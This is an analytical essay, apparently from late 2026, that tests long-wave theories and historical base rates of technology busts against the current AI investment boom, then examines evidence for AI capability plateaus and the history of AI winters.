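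If ChatGPT started a new revolution, the earlier pattern therefore implies a later crash than most commentators expect. Under that pattern, a crash between 2028 and 2031, as in Bajarin's scenario, would mean the revolution had started between 1999 and 2013.

### Comparison with a constant chance

The simplest alternative is that a major crash is equally likely every year. Four more crashes occurred in the 207 years after the first, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. With so few crashes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 4 per cent. This estimate covers only the crashes on Perez's list. Busts in single industries are more common, so it does not measure the chance of a bust confined to AI.

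The table compares the methods, assuming that no major crash happens before the end of 2026.

| Assumption | Central estimate | 95% prediction interval | Chance of a crash in 2027–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes keep their past spacing | 2052 | 1999–2104 | 11% |
| AI revolution began in 2012 | 2034 | 2020–2047 | 67% |
| AI revolution began in 2022 | 2044 | 2030–2057 | 10% |
| Constant chance of 2% a year | None | None | 18% |

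Moving the assumed start of the revolution by ten years changes the estimated chance of a crash in the next decade from 67 to 10 per cent. Forecasters can therefore get very different answers by choosing different start dates, and the theory doesn't specify which date to use. An estimate based on the spacing of past crashes gives 11 per cent, which is lower than the estimate that assumes a constant chance of a crash. Taken at face value, the spacing of past crashes is a reason to worry less about the next ten years.

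The even spacing of the crashes is some evidence of a rhythm. If crashes came at random, with the same chance every year, four gaps would be this even only about one time in forty. But Perez lists one major crash for each revolution, and she notes that smaller booms and busts often come before the major bubble. Leaving out the smaller crashes, such as the American panic of 1907, makes the rest look more evenly spaced. She also combines 2000 and 2008 into one crash, which has the same effect. If they are counted separately, random timing would produce gaps as even as the new set about one time in eight, which is not unusual.

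### How earlier forecasts turned out

Supporters of long waves can point to some apparent successes. Grinin and colleagues write that Kondratieff used his theory in the 1920s to forecast the Great Depression. His chronology had a downswing beginning between 1914 and 1920, and earlier downswings had lasted about 20 to 35 years, so the Depression fell within the predicted period. But the prediction was not very precise. If such depressions came at random once every 55 years on average, the spacing Schumpeter suggested, a 25-year period would have a 37 per cent chance of containing at least one. The American boom of the 1920s also came during the supposed downswing.

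In the late 1970s, Forrester warned that the economy was near the top of a long wave and that a depression could follow in the 1980s. The depression did not come. The recession early in that decade was deep, but by 1984 the American economy was growing quickly again. World growth was about 3 per cent a year from 1974 to 1991, according to Korotayev and Tsirel's figures. Forrester was right that growth would be slower than in the 1960s, although the slowdown was already apparent when he gave his warning.

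Mensch's theory implied that the stagnation of the 1970s would lead to a burst of basic innovations. He got the approximate timing right, since innovation did pick up in the 1980s according to the text-based patent index. But the key innovation, the microprocessor, doesn't fit his explanation, because Intel introduced it in 1971, before the slowdown that was supposed to bring such inventions to market.

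Mensch's work also suggests a way to forecast that doesn't depend on fixed wave dates. *Stalemate in Technology, 1925-1935* explains the Great Depression by an imbalance between innovations that expand markets and innovations that make existing production more efficient. When too few innovations expand markets, the economy becomes unstable, but also ready for new basic innovations. A forecaster could in principle measure the ratio of the two kinds, but would have to classify innovations as they appeared. AI is hard to classify because it can both create new products and cut the cost of old ones.

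#### Perez's golden age

Burnett credits Perez with identifying the dot-com crash "in real time" and with correctly predicting another crisis within about a decade. The first claim is fair, but the crash had already begun when her book appeared in 2002, so she did not forecast it. The second claim is doubtful, because the book treated the dot-com crash itself as the turning point.

In her 2009 paper, Perez added the 2008 crisis, arguing that the two crashes together were the equivalent of 1929. She had good reason to distinguish the two bubbles, because attractive opportunities in new technology drove the first and cheap credit drove the second. But by her own definition, only the first kind is a major technology bubble. Counting both as one event allowed her to keep the sequence after the predicted golden age had failed to arrive.

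Perez's prediction of a golden age after the crash can be checked, at least roughly. Perez (2012) wrote in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* that the world was "at a crucial turning point". A chart she published at about the same time marks the recession then under way as "2007–???" with the words "We are here". In 2024 she still placed the world on the threshold of a golden age. By then, 24 years had passed since the dot-com crash and 16 since the financial crisis. Both periods are longer than any of the recessions between earlier crashes and golden ages, which lasted between 2 and 13 years by her 2015 account.

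The golden age could still come, but someone who invested in 2002 or 2012 expecting it to begin soon would have been many years too early.

#### Two opposite readings of 2008

Korotayev and Tsirel published their analysis of world output in January 2010, just after the financial crisis. They believed they had found a regular cycle of 52 to 53 years, but they could not tell whether the crisis was a pause in the upswing or the start of a downswing.

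Korotayev and Tsirel got their more optimistic reading by extending their fitted curve, in which each upswing has two peaks. They calculated that a new upswing would start in 2011 or 2012 and reach its maximum between 2018 and 2020. They warned that small changes in the data could considerably shift the shorter wave that creates the double peak. They also struggled to identify a source of faster growth. Information technology seemed to be running out of potential, and they saw no new technology that could revive the economy within two or three years. They placed their hopes mainly on the spread of existing technology to poorer countries, and partly on electric and hybrid cars.

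The pessimistic reading relied on the size of the crisis. It looked to them more like the deep slumps of 1929–33 and 1973–74 than an ordinary recession, and they placed those slumps at the boundary between an upswing and a downswing. If so, the downswing had begun three to five years early, which they blamed largely on mistakes by politicians, above all the Bush administration. But the comparison with 1929 depends on which of their two chronologies is used. In one, the downswing began in 1914, so the 1929 crash came in the middle of it.

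The optimistic forecast failed. World output grew more slowly in 2019 than in 2011, and the pandemic made it shrink in 2020. The pandemic was an outside shock, but growth had not been rising towards a peak before it. The pessimistic reading did better, and Korotayev later adopted it. His 2023 paper with Leonid and Anton Grinin dates the downswing from 2007 to the 2020s.

The analysis was of little use as a forecast in 2010, though. Someone who gives two opposite outcomes equal chances gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each event, whichever happens, and so does someone who knows nothing. Korotayev and Tsirel could not tell which half of the cycle they were in, even with data about 2008 and a supposedly known cycle length.

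### Do waves forecast a sequence instead of a year?

Perez has an answer to most of these criticisms. In her 2015 essay, she wrote that the same kind of process recurs in each surge, but its timing and length vary. On this view, calculations from the average gap between crashes don't address the theory's main claim, which is about the order in which events tend to occur. A doctor can similarly know the usual stages of an illness without knowing how long each will last in a particular patient.

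This is a fair defence of Perez, who has not used the gaps to predict the year of an AI crash. But it doesn't help commentators who use her theory to argue that a crash is close. If the stages vary widely in length, their order cannot show that the next one is about to begin.

Grinin and colleagues accept that past trends cannot fully determine the future, but think forecasters can use long cycles to tentatively identify when a new technological system will form. They suggest the 2030s, or possibly a decade later. Giving such a broad range is more honest than naming a single year, but it is too imprecise for an investor or a government planning for the next few years. They also think the long waves may disappear or change radically once the breakthrough is complete. If so, forecasters could not rely on the same pattern to date later crashes.

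Forecasters might instead work out the current stage from what companies and investors are doing. Bajarin lists signs that would distinguish a boom heading for a crash from the steady spread of a mature technology:

- Before a crash, data centres would have persistent idle capacity, spending on AI would stay concentrated in a few uses, and smaller companies would borrow more.
- In a period of steady spread, data centres would stay busy, prices would fall as use grew, and businesses would move AI from experiments into their regular budgets.

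In January 2026 Bajarin thought all the signs pointed to AI spreading steadily. These signs are worth watching, but they would be just as informative if long waves did not exist, because idle data centres and risky loans indicate overbuilding in any industry. The wave theory would improve on them only if knowing AI's place in the sequence made forecasts more accurate, and nobody has shown that it does.

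Testing such forecasts would also take a long time. Major crashes on Perez's list come about twice a century, so a forecaster who made one prediction per crash would need several lifetimes to build up a record. Meanwhile, historians can keep adjusting the stages to fit events. Phenomenal World (2024) argues that people can understand the full shape of a growth wave only in retrospect, citing the mistakes of an influential earlier forecast.

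Even a crash in AI shares might not settle where AI belongs in a wave. Perez writes that smaller "precursor bubbles" often burst before the main one, and that the quick recovery afterwards makes investors more confident. If AI shares collapsed in 2027, supporters of her theory could call it the major crash of a sixth revolution, a precursor to that crash, or a third crash in the computing revolution. Depending on which they chose, they would expect a golden age, a larger bubble or neither.

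## What past technology investment booms say about the AI boom

Forecasters can estimate the risk of an AI bust without placing AI in a wave. Perez's scheme contains five major crashes, but investors have backed hundreds of new technologies over the past three centuries, and many of those booms also ended in heavy losses. Forecasters can use this larger set of cases to study how often booms fail and what the failures had in common.

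### How rational investors could produce a bubble

Perez blames technology bubbles on investors who stop asking what they are buying. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) built a model that produces a similar rise and fall in share prices even though every investor is rational. In the model, a new technology appears in an economy that runs on an old one, and nobody knows how much it would raise productivity. A few small firms try it while investors watch the results. Eventually, either the whole economy adopts the new technology or it stays in a niche, as airships did.

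Switching makes sense only if the expected gain in productivity is larger than

−ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ².

Here κ is the share of capital lost in switching, γ measures how much investors dislike risk, and σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain. A increases with the time left for the gain to build up. The first term covers the cost of switching and the second compensates for the risk. Under the model's standard settings, with twelve years left and σ at 2 percentage points, the expected gain must be at least 1.7 percentage points a year.

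Good news about the technology raises the small firms' expected profits, which pushes their share prices up. It also makes a general switch to it more likely, after which any disappointment would hurt the whole economy instead of a few firms. Investors can't diversify away that risk, so they demand a higher return, which pushes prices down. The first effect is stronger early on, but the second can outweigh it as the switch approaches, and prices then fall even though the technology is succeeding.

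In the model, investors never expect prices to fall, and on average they earn a fair return. Historians see a bubble partly because they look back only at technologies that the economy went on to adopt. Pástor and Veronesi therefore call these bubbles "unpredictable ex ante".

They found the predicted pattern in two American episodes. Between 1997 and 2002, the volatility of Nasdaq shares tripled and their beta, a measure of how strongly they move with the whole market, doubled. Prices hit bottom in 2002, and productivity growth then accelerated. Railway shares fell further than others up to and during 1857, soon after the lines began to spread west of the Mississippi.

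Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and concluded that it probably doesn't explain bubbles. In the model's simpler version, the economy decides once, on a fixed date, whether to adopt the technology. If investors are almost convinced as that date approaches, a little good news can change their forecast from "never" to "now", and the risk jumps. Real firms can adopt a technology whenever they like. When Gutierrez and Ready ran the version that allows this, each piece of good news brought adoption only slightly closer, and share prices rose throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had reported the ratio of price to book value for this version, and that ratio can fall while prices rise if the firms' capital grows faster.

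The effect is also limited in size. Under Gutierrez and Ready's formulas, an immediate switch lowers the price of the new firms' shares by the fraction 1 − e^(−γA²σ²), compared with no switch and the same expected gain. In the example above, the reduction is 13 per cent. Raising the uncertainty to 3 percentage points increases it to 26 per cent, which is still far less than dot-com shares lost.

Gutierrez and Ready found that profitability dropped sharply as dot-com shares collapsed, whereas the model requires share prices to fall while expected profits are still rising. In March 2026 they found AI companies' share prices and profits rising together. Share prices have fallen since October while demand for AI has stayed strong, which looks more like the model's pattern, but worries about debt could have caused the falls just as easily.

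This criticism doesn't undermine an earlier idea from Pástor and Veronesi, that uncertainty about growth raises the value of a share. In the basic formula for valuing a share, price equals next year's dividend divided by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate of dividends. Suppose the dividend is $1 and r is 10 per cent. If growth is certain to be 5 per cent, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 2 or 8 per cent, the share is worth either $12.50 or $50, so investors should pay $31.25, although expected growth is still 5 per cent. When they learn which growth rate is correct, the price will fall or rise by 60 per cent.

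A high valuation followed by a large fall is therefore weak evidence that investors were foolish, and it is of little use to forecasters. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), a column in Advisor Perspectives, notes that these models don't predict when the AI boom will end or whether it will end badly.

### Which technologies attract bubbles

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared 88 technologies from about 150 years, including many that never had a bubble. The cases without bubbles are essential because if every technology came with an exciting story about the future, whether or not it had a bubble, the story would not help tell the two groups apart.

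They found that bubbles were more likely when it was uncertain how anyone would make money from the technology, and when the public could buy shares in "pure plays", companies devoted to it. Bubbles were also more likely when inexperienced investors entered the market and when the technology made a good story.

AI meets at least the first two conditions, although much of the spending comes from companies such as Microsoft and Google, which have large businesses besides AI. The conditions are less objective than share prices, because a historian who knows about a crash may more readily see uncertainty and naive investors before it. They also indicate which technologies are prone to bubbles, but not how long a bubble will last.

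How long a boom lasts can matter more to an investor than whether it ends in a bust. Goldfarb and Kirsch cite an index of 400 dot-com shares that rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80 per cent in nine months. Someone who bought at the start and held through the crash still doubled their money. Someone who correctly predicted a bust at the end of 1997 and sold missed that gain, while someone who bought at the peak lost four-fifths of their money. The Nasdaq index as a whole did not return to its peak, after inflation, until January 2018.

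*The Economist*'s *Free exchange* column used data from the consultancy Gartner, which has tracked fashionable technologies for decades, to estimate that perhaps a fifth follow the familiar path from excitement to disappointment and then to success. Of those that reach disappointment, six in ten never recover. Gartner's ratings measure enthusiasm, not share prices, so they can't give a base rate for busts. But they do show that drawing lessons only from railways, cars and the internet is misleading, because all three recovered.

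### Gildea's count of building booms

The most relevant base rate for AI comes from booms that needed a lot of physical construction. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 such booms. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) reported that three in four ended in a bust. Examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak.

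Starting with 800 technologies is an advantage, because a list of famous manias would consist almost entirely of busts. But the 200 booms could still be a biased sample, because booms that fade into steady growth are easier to overlook than those that bankrupt their investors and leave behind court cases, newspaper stories and memoirs. If the count includes all 150 or so busts but only half of the booms that ended quietly, the true share of busts is about 60 per cent, not 75.

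Overlapping booms also make the bust rate less certain, because one financial panic can end several of them. If 200 booms were independent, the margin of error would put the bust rate between about 69 and 81 per cent. If they contain only as much information as 50 independent booms, the range widens to between 63 and 87 per cent. Even that range is far narrower than a forecaster could get from Perez's five crashes.

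The definition of a bust also matters. Warren and Gildea give the median fall, 58 per cent, but not the smallest fall that counts as a bust. A threshold of 30 per cent would include many ordinary slumps in volatile industries, while one of 70 per cent would exclude more than half of their busts.

### From a base rate to a forecast

A forecaster can adjust a base rate for what is unusual about the present case. Bayes' rule does this most simply with odds:

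new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how common a piece of evidence is in booms that end in busts, divided by how common it is in booms that don't. Three busts for every boom without one means the odds of a bust are 3 to 1. Warren and Gildea regard strong demand from paying customers as the main difference between AI and past busts. Suppose, for illustration, that such demand is half as common in booms that end in busts as in booms that don't. The likelihood ratio is then one half, which lowers the odds of a bust to 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60 per cent.

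But two other features point towards failure: investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it borrowed, is paying for construction. If heavy borrowing were 1.5 times as common in booms that fail as in those that don't, the odds of failure would rise again, to 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. A forecaster can't keep multiplying the odds as if each feature were independent, though. Companies often borrow because their customers don't yet pay enough, so the evidence on debt and demand partly measures the same thing.

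This evidence does not show when a bust would happen. A 60 per cent chance of a bust at some point is equivalent to a constant chance of about 9 per cent a year if the boom will be settled within ten years, or 26 per cent a year if it will be settled within three. Gildea's base rate is consistent with both, because it measures how booms ended, not how much longer a boom of a given age would last.

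### Deutsche Bank's warning signs

At the end of November 2026, Deutsche Bank's analysts published a study of 19 technologies from the past 200 years, including railways, electricity and semiconductors, in which they tried to estimate when booms turn to bust. *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), from the financial news site 中金在线, describes the five warning signs they looked for in share prices.

| Warning sign | Reached by AI shares? |
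|---|---|
| Shares in the leading companies have doubled in two years | Yes |
| They have also risen at least 50 per cent more than the rest of the market | Yes |
| The price-to-earnings ratio, using average earnings over the business cycle, is more than 1.5 times its 20-year average | Yes |
| An index weighted by company size has beaten one that weights companies equally by 25 per cent in two years | No |
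| The number of companies that qualify as leaders has doubled in three years | No |

In earlier technology cycles that showed three signs, shares fell by a median of 67 per cent from peak to trough, adjusted for inflation. The analysts found that a severe fall was more likely when more signs were present.

However, the three signs that AI shows are not independent pieces of evidence. If the leaders' share prices double while other shares rise by less than a third, the leaders automatically meet the second sign, whichever way the 50 per cent is calculated. Fast-rising prices also push up the ratio of prices to earnings. And dividing 19 technologies into six groups, from no signs to five, leaves about three in each group on average, so the 67 per cent figure may depend on very few cases.

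Every share index also falls at some point. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, lost nearly half its value after 2000. The 67 per cent figure is alarming only to the extent that it exceeds the falls for technologies with fewer signs, or for the market as a whole.

The choice of technologies creates a selection problem of the kind that Pástor and Veronesi described. All 19 became important throughout the economy, but investors at the time couldn't know which technologies would. Including failed technologies might make the typical fall larger, since their shares can lose all their value. It could also weaken the link between the warning signs and later falls if some failures came without any warning signs.

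The study estimates timing from an even smaller group. 中财网's *200年股市研究警示：AI投资黄金期2027或结束* (2026) reports that in seven comparable information technologies, shares did best relative to the market a median of 5.42 years after commercial launch, and half of the typical outperformance had gone by the tenth year. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would put the peak in spring 2028.

Seven cases are far too few to justify two decimal places. Even if the seven were independent, the next technology's peak would have only a 75 per cent chance of falling between the earliest and latest of theirs. They are probably not independent, because any that were on the market in 2000 went through the same crash. The starting date is also open to dispute, and counting from GPT-3's commercial launch in 2020 moves the expected peak to about the end of 2025.

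Shares can lag behind the market while still rising, so a peak in relative performance is not necessarily a bust. The analysts did not forecast an imminent crash, and Werther (2026) explains in *Achtung* that they saw no reason for panic even with three signs present. Previous shake-outs usually needed an outside trigger, such as a recession or a shortage of finance, and the analysts thought both were unlikely in the near future.

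### AI investment at the end of 2026

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest American technology companies at $380 billion in 2025 and expected roughly twice that in 2026. They warn that these companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. Bajarin, by contrast, thought in January that the companies' profits would protect the boom from nervous lenders. Both could be right at different times, because profits may cover this year's construction but not next year's.

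Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. But companies have committed to many more. To cover the cost of those due in the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year, to 2.7 times its current level. If it grew by 40 per cent a year, it would nearly double but cover only 73 per cent of the cost. Companies could reduce the shortfall by cancelling chip orders, but this would hurt the chipmakers.

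The 143 per cent figure also depends on how long chips last. Servaas Storm, an economist who forecasts that the data-centre bubble will burst, argues that specialized AI chips may be obsolete within two or three years. If chips made up half of a data centre's yearly cost and lost their value twice as fast as the estimate assumes, total cost would rise by half and revenue would cover 95 per cent of it. Storm also expects revenue to grow too slowly to repay the $5 trillion planned for 2026–30. The present figures don't support that forecast, but the planned spending is much larger than the spending that revenue now covers.

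It is also unclear who ultimately pays for AI computing. Deutsche Bank questions whether all demand for computing comes from end users, according to 金融界's *AI撑增长、风险暗中发酵！德意志银行：2027年全球增速小幅升至3.5%* (2026), a summary of the bank's outlook for 2027. An AI developer that rents chips with investors' money adds to infrastructure revenue, but that revenue may disappear when the investors stop paying. The bank is particularly concerned about "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing power. They have borrowed heavily and depend on a few large customers and suppliers.

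#### Comparisons with railways

The American railway boom shows how a shortage of finance can turn overbuilding into a general crisis. Railway companies borrowed heavily to build lines ahead of demand. According to EconoFact, they eventually offered more bonds than investors wanted, and many failed, bringing down one of New York's largest banks. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, reports more than a hundred railway bankruptcies and a five-year depression.

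Whether the AI boom is bigger than the railway boom depends on the measure. Tiarsmith reports a Brookings Institution projection that AI construction will take a larger share of the economy than the railways did. If that spending stopped, the effect on construction and employment could therefore be larger too. But AI makes up a smaller share of investors' stock market wealth than railways did. Deutsche Bank's analysts put AI companies at about 30 per cent of the value of America's hundred largest listed companies, down from 37 per cent in 2025, compared with nearly 80 per cent for railways at their height.

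The number of past busts also depends on how researchers define them. The railways can count as one bust, two or three, depending on whether a researcher counts countries and building booms separately. Perez dates the railway crash to 1847, when the British mania ended. Pástor and Veronesi place the American turning point around 1857, and the best-known American railway panic came in 1873.

#### The falls since October

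AI shares began to fall in October. On 9 October, Deutsche Bank's strategists stopped recommending technology shares to clients and warned of a possible sharp reversal. By 26 October, the largest growth and technology companies had lost 7 per cent (MacroBusiness, *Is the AI crash over?*, 2026). *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) linked the losses to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres.

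The main index of chip companies then dropped 17 per cent in the week of 20 November. It lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, still about 12 per cent below its record, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

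The table compares these losses with the median falls in the two historical studies. Its figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the one for Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, is measured from the start of October rather than from the peak in its share price.

| | Fall so far | Further fall needed for a total of 58% | Further fall needed for a total of 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 12% | 52% | 62% |
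| Chip companies | 25% | 44% | 56% |
| Nvidia | 34% | 36% | 50% |

Even Nvidia would have to lose more than a third of its remaining value to match Gildea's median bust. Its fall could still count as a bust, because about half of his busts were smaller than that, but after two months it is too early to tell whether the fall will last. The wider technology market has fallen far less than Nvidia or Gildea's median. AI also hasn't had the kind of shake-out that Deutsche Bank's analysts describe. They found almost no bankruptcies, forced mergers or other signs of distress among AI companies.

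The outside pressures on the boom are mixed. EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank* (2026) reports the bank's view that the recent losses lack the economic warning signs usually linked to deeper falls. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, and new claims for unemployment benefit averaged only 196,000. Finance is a greater concern than the wider economy. In its outlook for 2027, the bank notes that large central banks have started to raise interest rates again and that markets often underestimate how far they will go. Higher rates would hurt the indebted neoclouds first, and could cause the kind of shortage of finance that ended earlier booms.

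### What a wave would add

Like Bajarin's signs of a coming crash, these indicators don't depend on a fifty-year cycle. They can also change within months, whereas the economy's position in a long wave stays the same for years. Bajarin saw none of his signs in January, but by December a forecaster could see one of them, heavy borrowing by smaller companies, in those companies' accounts.

Deutsche Bank's October warning is a useful comparison because it got the timing right and was based on the balance of risk and reward, not on long waves. One success proves little, since strategists issue many warnings. But anyone can collect such warnings, including the false alarms, and score them within a few years.

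Perez's theory could still help investors and governments anticipate what happens after a crash. It implies that a bust will leave behind useful infrastructure and that the technology will keep spreading. But that expectation may not depend on the existence of long waves. Krugman (2025) makes a similar point from history alone, describing a boom in which enthusiasts were right about the technology and investors still lost most of their money. AI may also fit Perez's pattern less well than railways did. Railway track remained useful for decades after its owners went bankrupt, but if Storm is right about the life of AI chips, much of today's equipment will be obsolete before a recovery begins, although the buildings and power connections would last longer.

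Researchers could use Gildea's sample to test directly whether waves matter for busts. Without knowing how each boom ended, they would assign it to the installation or deployment half of one of Perez's revolutions. If waves matter, booms in the installation half should fail more often. With about 100 booms in each half and an overall failure rate of 75 per cent, the test would usually detect a difference of 17 percentage points or more, though overlapping booms would reduce its power. The two examples that Warren and Gildea mention fit the theory poorly, since British bicycles failed after Perez's crash of 1890–93 and American nuclear power failed decades before her next one.

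## Capability plateaus and AI winters

Some people who expect an AI bust also expect the technology to stall. Share prices are poor evidence of whether it will, because investors can overestimate or underestimate a technology. Long-wave theorists usually describe how technologies stop growing with an S-curve, which Grubler and Nakicenovic fitted to canals and railways.

### Why early growth does not reveal its ceiling

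Grubler and Nakicenovic knew where many of their curves ended, because canals and railways had long since stopped growing. Anyone who fits an S-curve to a technology that is still growing has to estimate the ceiling, and early data contain almost no information about it. For a quantity that starts at 1, the logistic curve is

N = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt)),

where K is the ceiling, t is time and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. The table compares two ceilings with unlimited growth when r is 0.5.

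| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 129.3 | 148.4 |
| 14 | 91.7 | 523.3 | 1,096.6 |

At time 4 the two S-curves differ by about 6 per cent, although one ceiling is ten times higher than the other. By time 10 they differ by more than a factor of two, but by then the lower curve is past its halfway point. The growth rate is r(1 − N/K), so a technology at 5 per cent of its ceiling grows only 5 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling.

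Nobody can measure AI that precisely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, corrected a modelling mistake early in 2026. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the main results for recent models by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier models less. An error that large exceeds the difference between the two curves at time 4.

AI might not follow a single S-curve. *人工智能70年* (张), an article on Deutsche Bank's review of seventy years of AI, describes a succession of methods: symbolic logic, expert systems, statistical learning, deep learning and now large language models. Each could have its own ceiling. If language models levelled off, AI as a whole would stall only until researchers found something better, which might take one year or twenty years.

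### Capability evidence from 2026

The most striking progress of 2026 was in mathematics. In mid-2025, the best AI systems only matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have since solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

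In October OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the results were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, so it did not need an enormous budget.

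*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) acknowledges that counts of solved problems are a crude measure. Trends in these counts are especially hard to interpret. A model that never improved would quickly solve the problems within its reach and then stop. If solutions to a fixed list of problems keep coming, either the models are improving or someone is spending more on each problem. A slower rate could simply mean that the remaining problems are harder.

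The cost of AI is also falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year. Cheaper AI doesn't prove that the best AI is improving, though, because companies could keep cutting the price of existing abilities during a plateau.

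In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of a new performance level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the best systems stopped improving, there would be no new levels, and the average rate of decline should slow towards 4.7-fold a year.

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows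 tenfold in a year.

The models are weaker at work that needs judgment and has no checkable answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

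These limits are real, but they would indicate a plateau only if the same tests gave similar results a year or more from now.

### Measurements that would show a plateau

Ordinary benchmark scores are bad at showing a plateau because they can't go above 100 per cent. As models approach that limit, their scores form an S-curve whatever happens to their underlying ability. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of the tasks. The November update added much longer tasks.

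The time horizon is a good test if there are enough long tasks to measure it, because it has no fixed maximum. If it grew less than twofold in a year, after growing tenfold a year, the slowdown would be marked, and far too large for a 20 per cent error to explain. A slightly longer doubling time would mean little. An S-curve that began by doubling every 3.6 months would be doubling every 4.0 months at a tenth of its ceiling.

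By the same arithmetic, a plateau could arrive quickly. On a logistic curve, a ceiling ten times higher delays the slowdown by only 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the present pace, and a ceiling a hundred times higher delays it by two years. So if growth is logistic, the belief that AI is still very far below its limits is a weaker reason to expect decades of growth than it might seem.

Forecasters could also watch an index that combines many tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. If the highest scores in both fields stayed flat for a year or more, that would be good evidence of a plateau. Flat scores in only one field would not be, since developers may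 have focused on the other.

Work that depends on judgment needs to be measured separately. AI could keep improving at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, without improving at tasks like those in Hong's test. Many customers would notice that plateau sooner than one in mathematics. So far, public tests show fast improvement on checkable tasks and a large remaining gap on the others. There are too few repeated measurements to tell how fast that gap is closing.

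### The winter of the 1970s

Historians usually identify two AI winters. The first followed promises made in the 1950s. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a few dozen Russian sentences, and suggested that machine translation could be solved within three to five years. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

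In 1966 a committee of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC, concluded that machines translated more slowly and less accurately than people, at about twice the cost. American agencies had spent roughly $20 million on machine translation, and they largely stopped funding it. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh review of AI for the Science Research Council in 1973, and public funding then ended at all but a few universities.

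DARPA, the American defence research agency, had been the most important funder of AI. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose, and DARPA became less willing to support open-ended work. It spent about $3 million a year on speech recognition from 1971 to 1976, then declined to fund the planned next stage. Complete figures for the field are hard to find, but funding for individual programmes like this one fell to almost nothing.

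Commercial success helped to end this winter. Around 1980 companies began to use expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, used one to configure orders. Competition between governments brought in more money. Japan began its ten-year Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and the United States and Britain responded with their own large programmes in 1983.

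### The winter of the late 1980s

The promises of the 1980s were just as ambitious. Japanese officials hoped for computers that could hold conversations, translate languages and reason like experts. DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and spent about an extra $1 billion on computing research over ten years.

This time private customers withdrew as well as governments. Many companies ran expert systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, until cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work. The expert systems were also hard to keep up to date. DARPA's computing office cut its AI spending after a change of leadership in 1987, and Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

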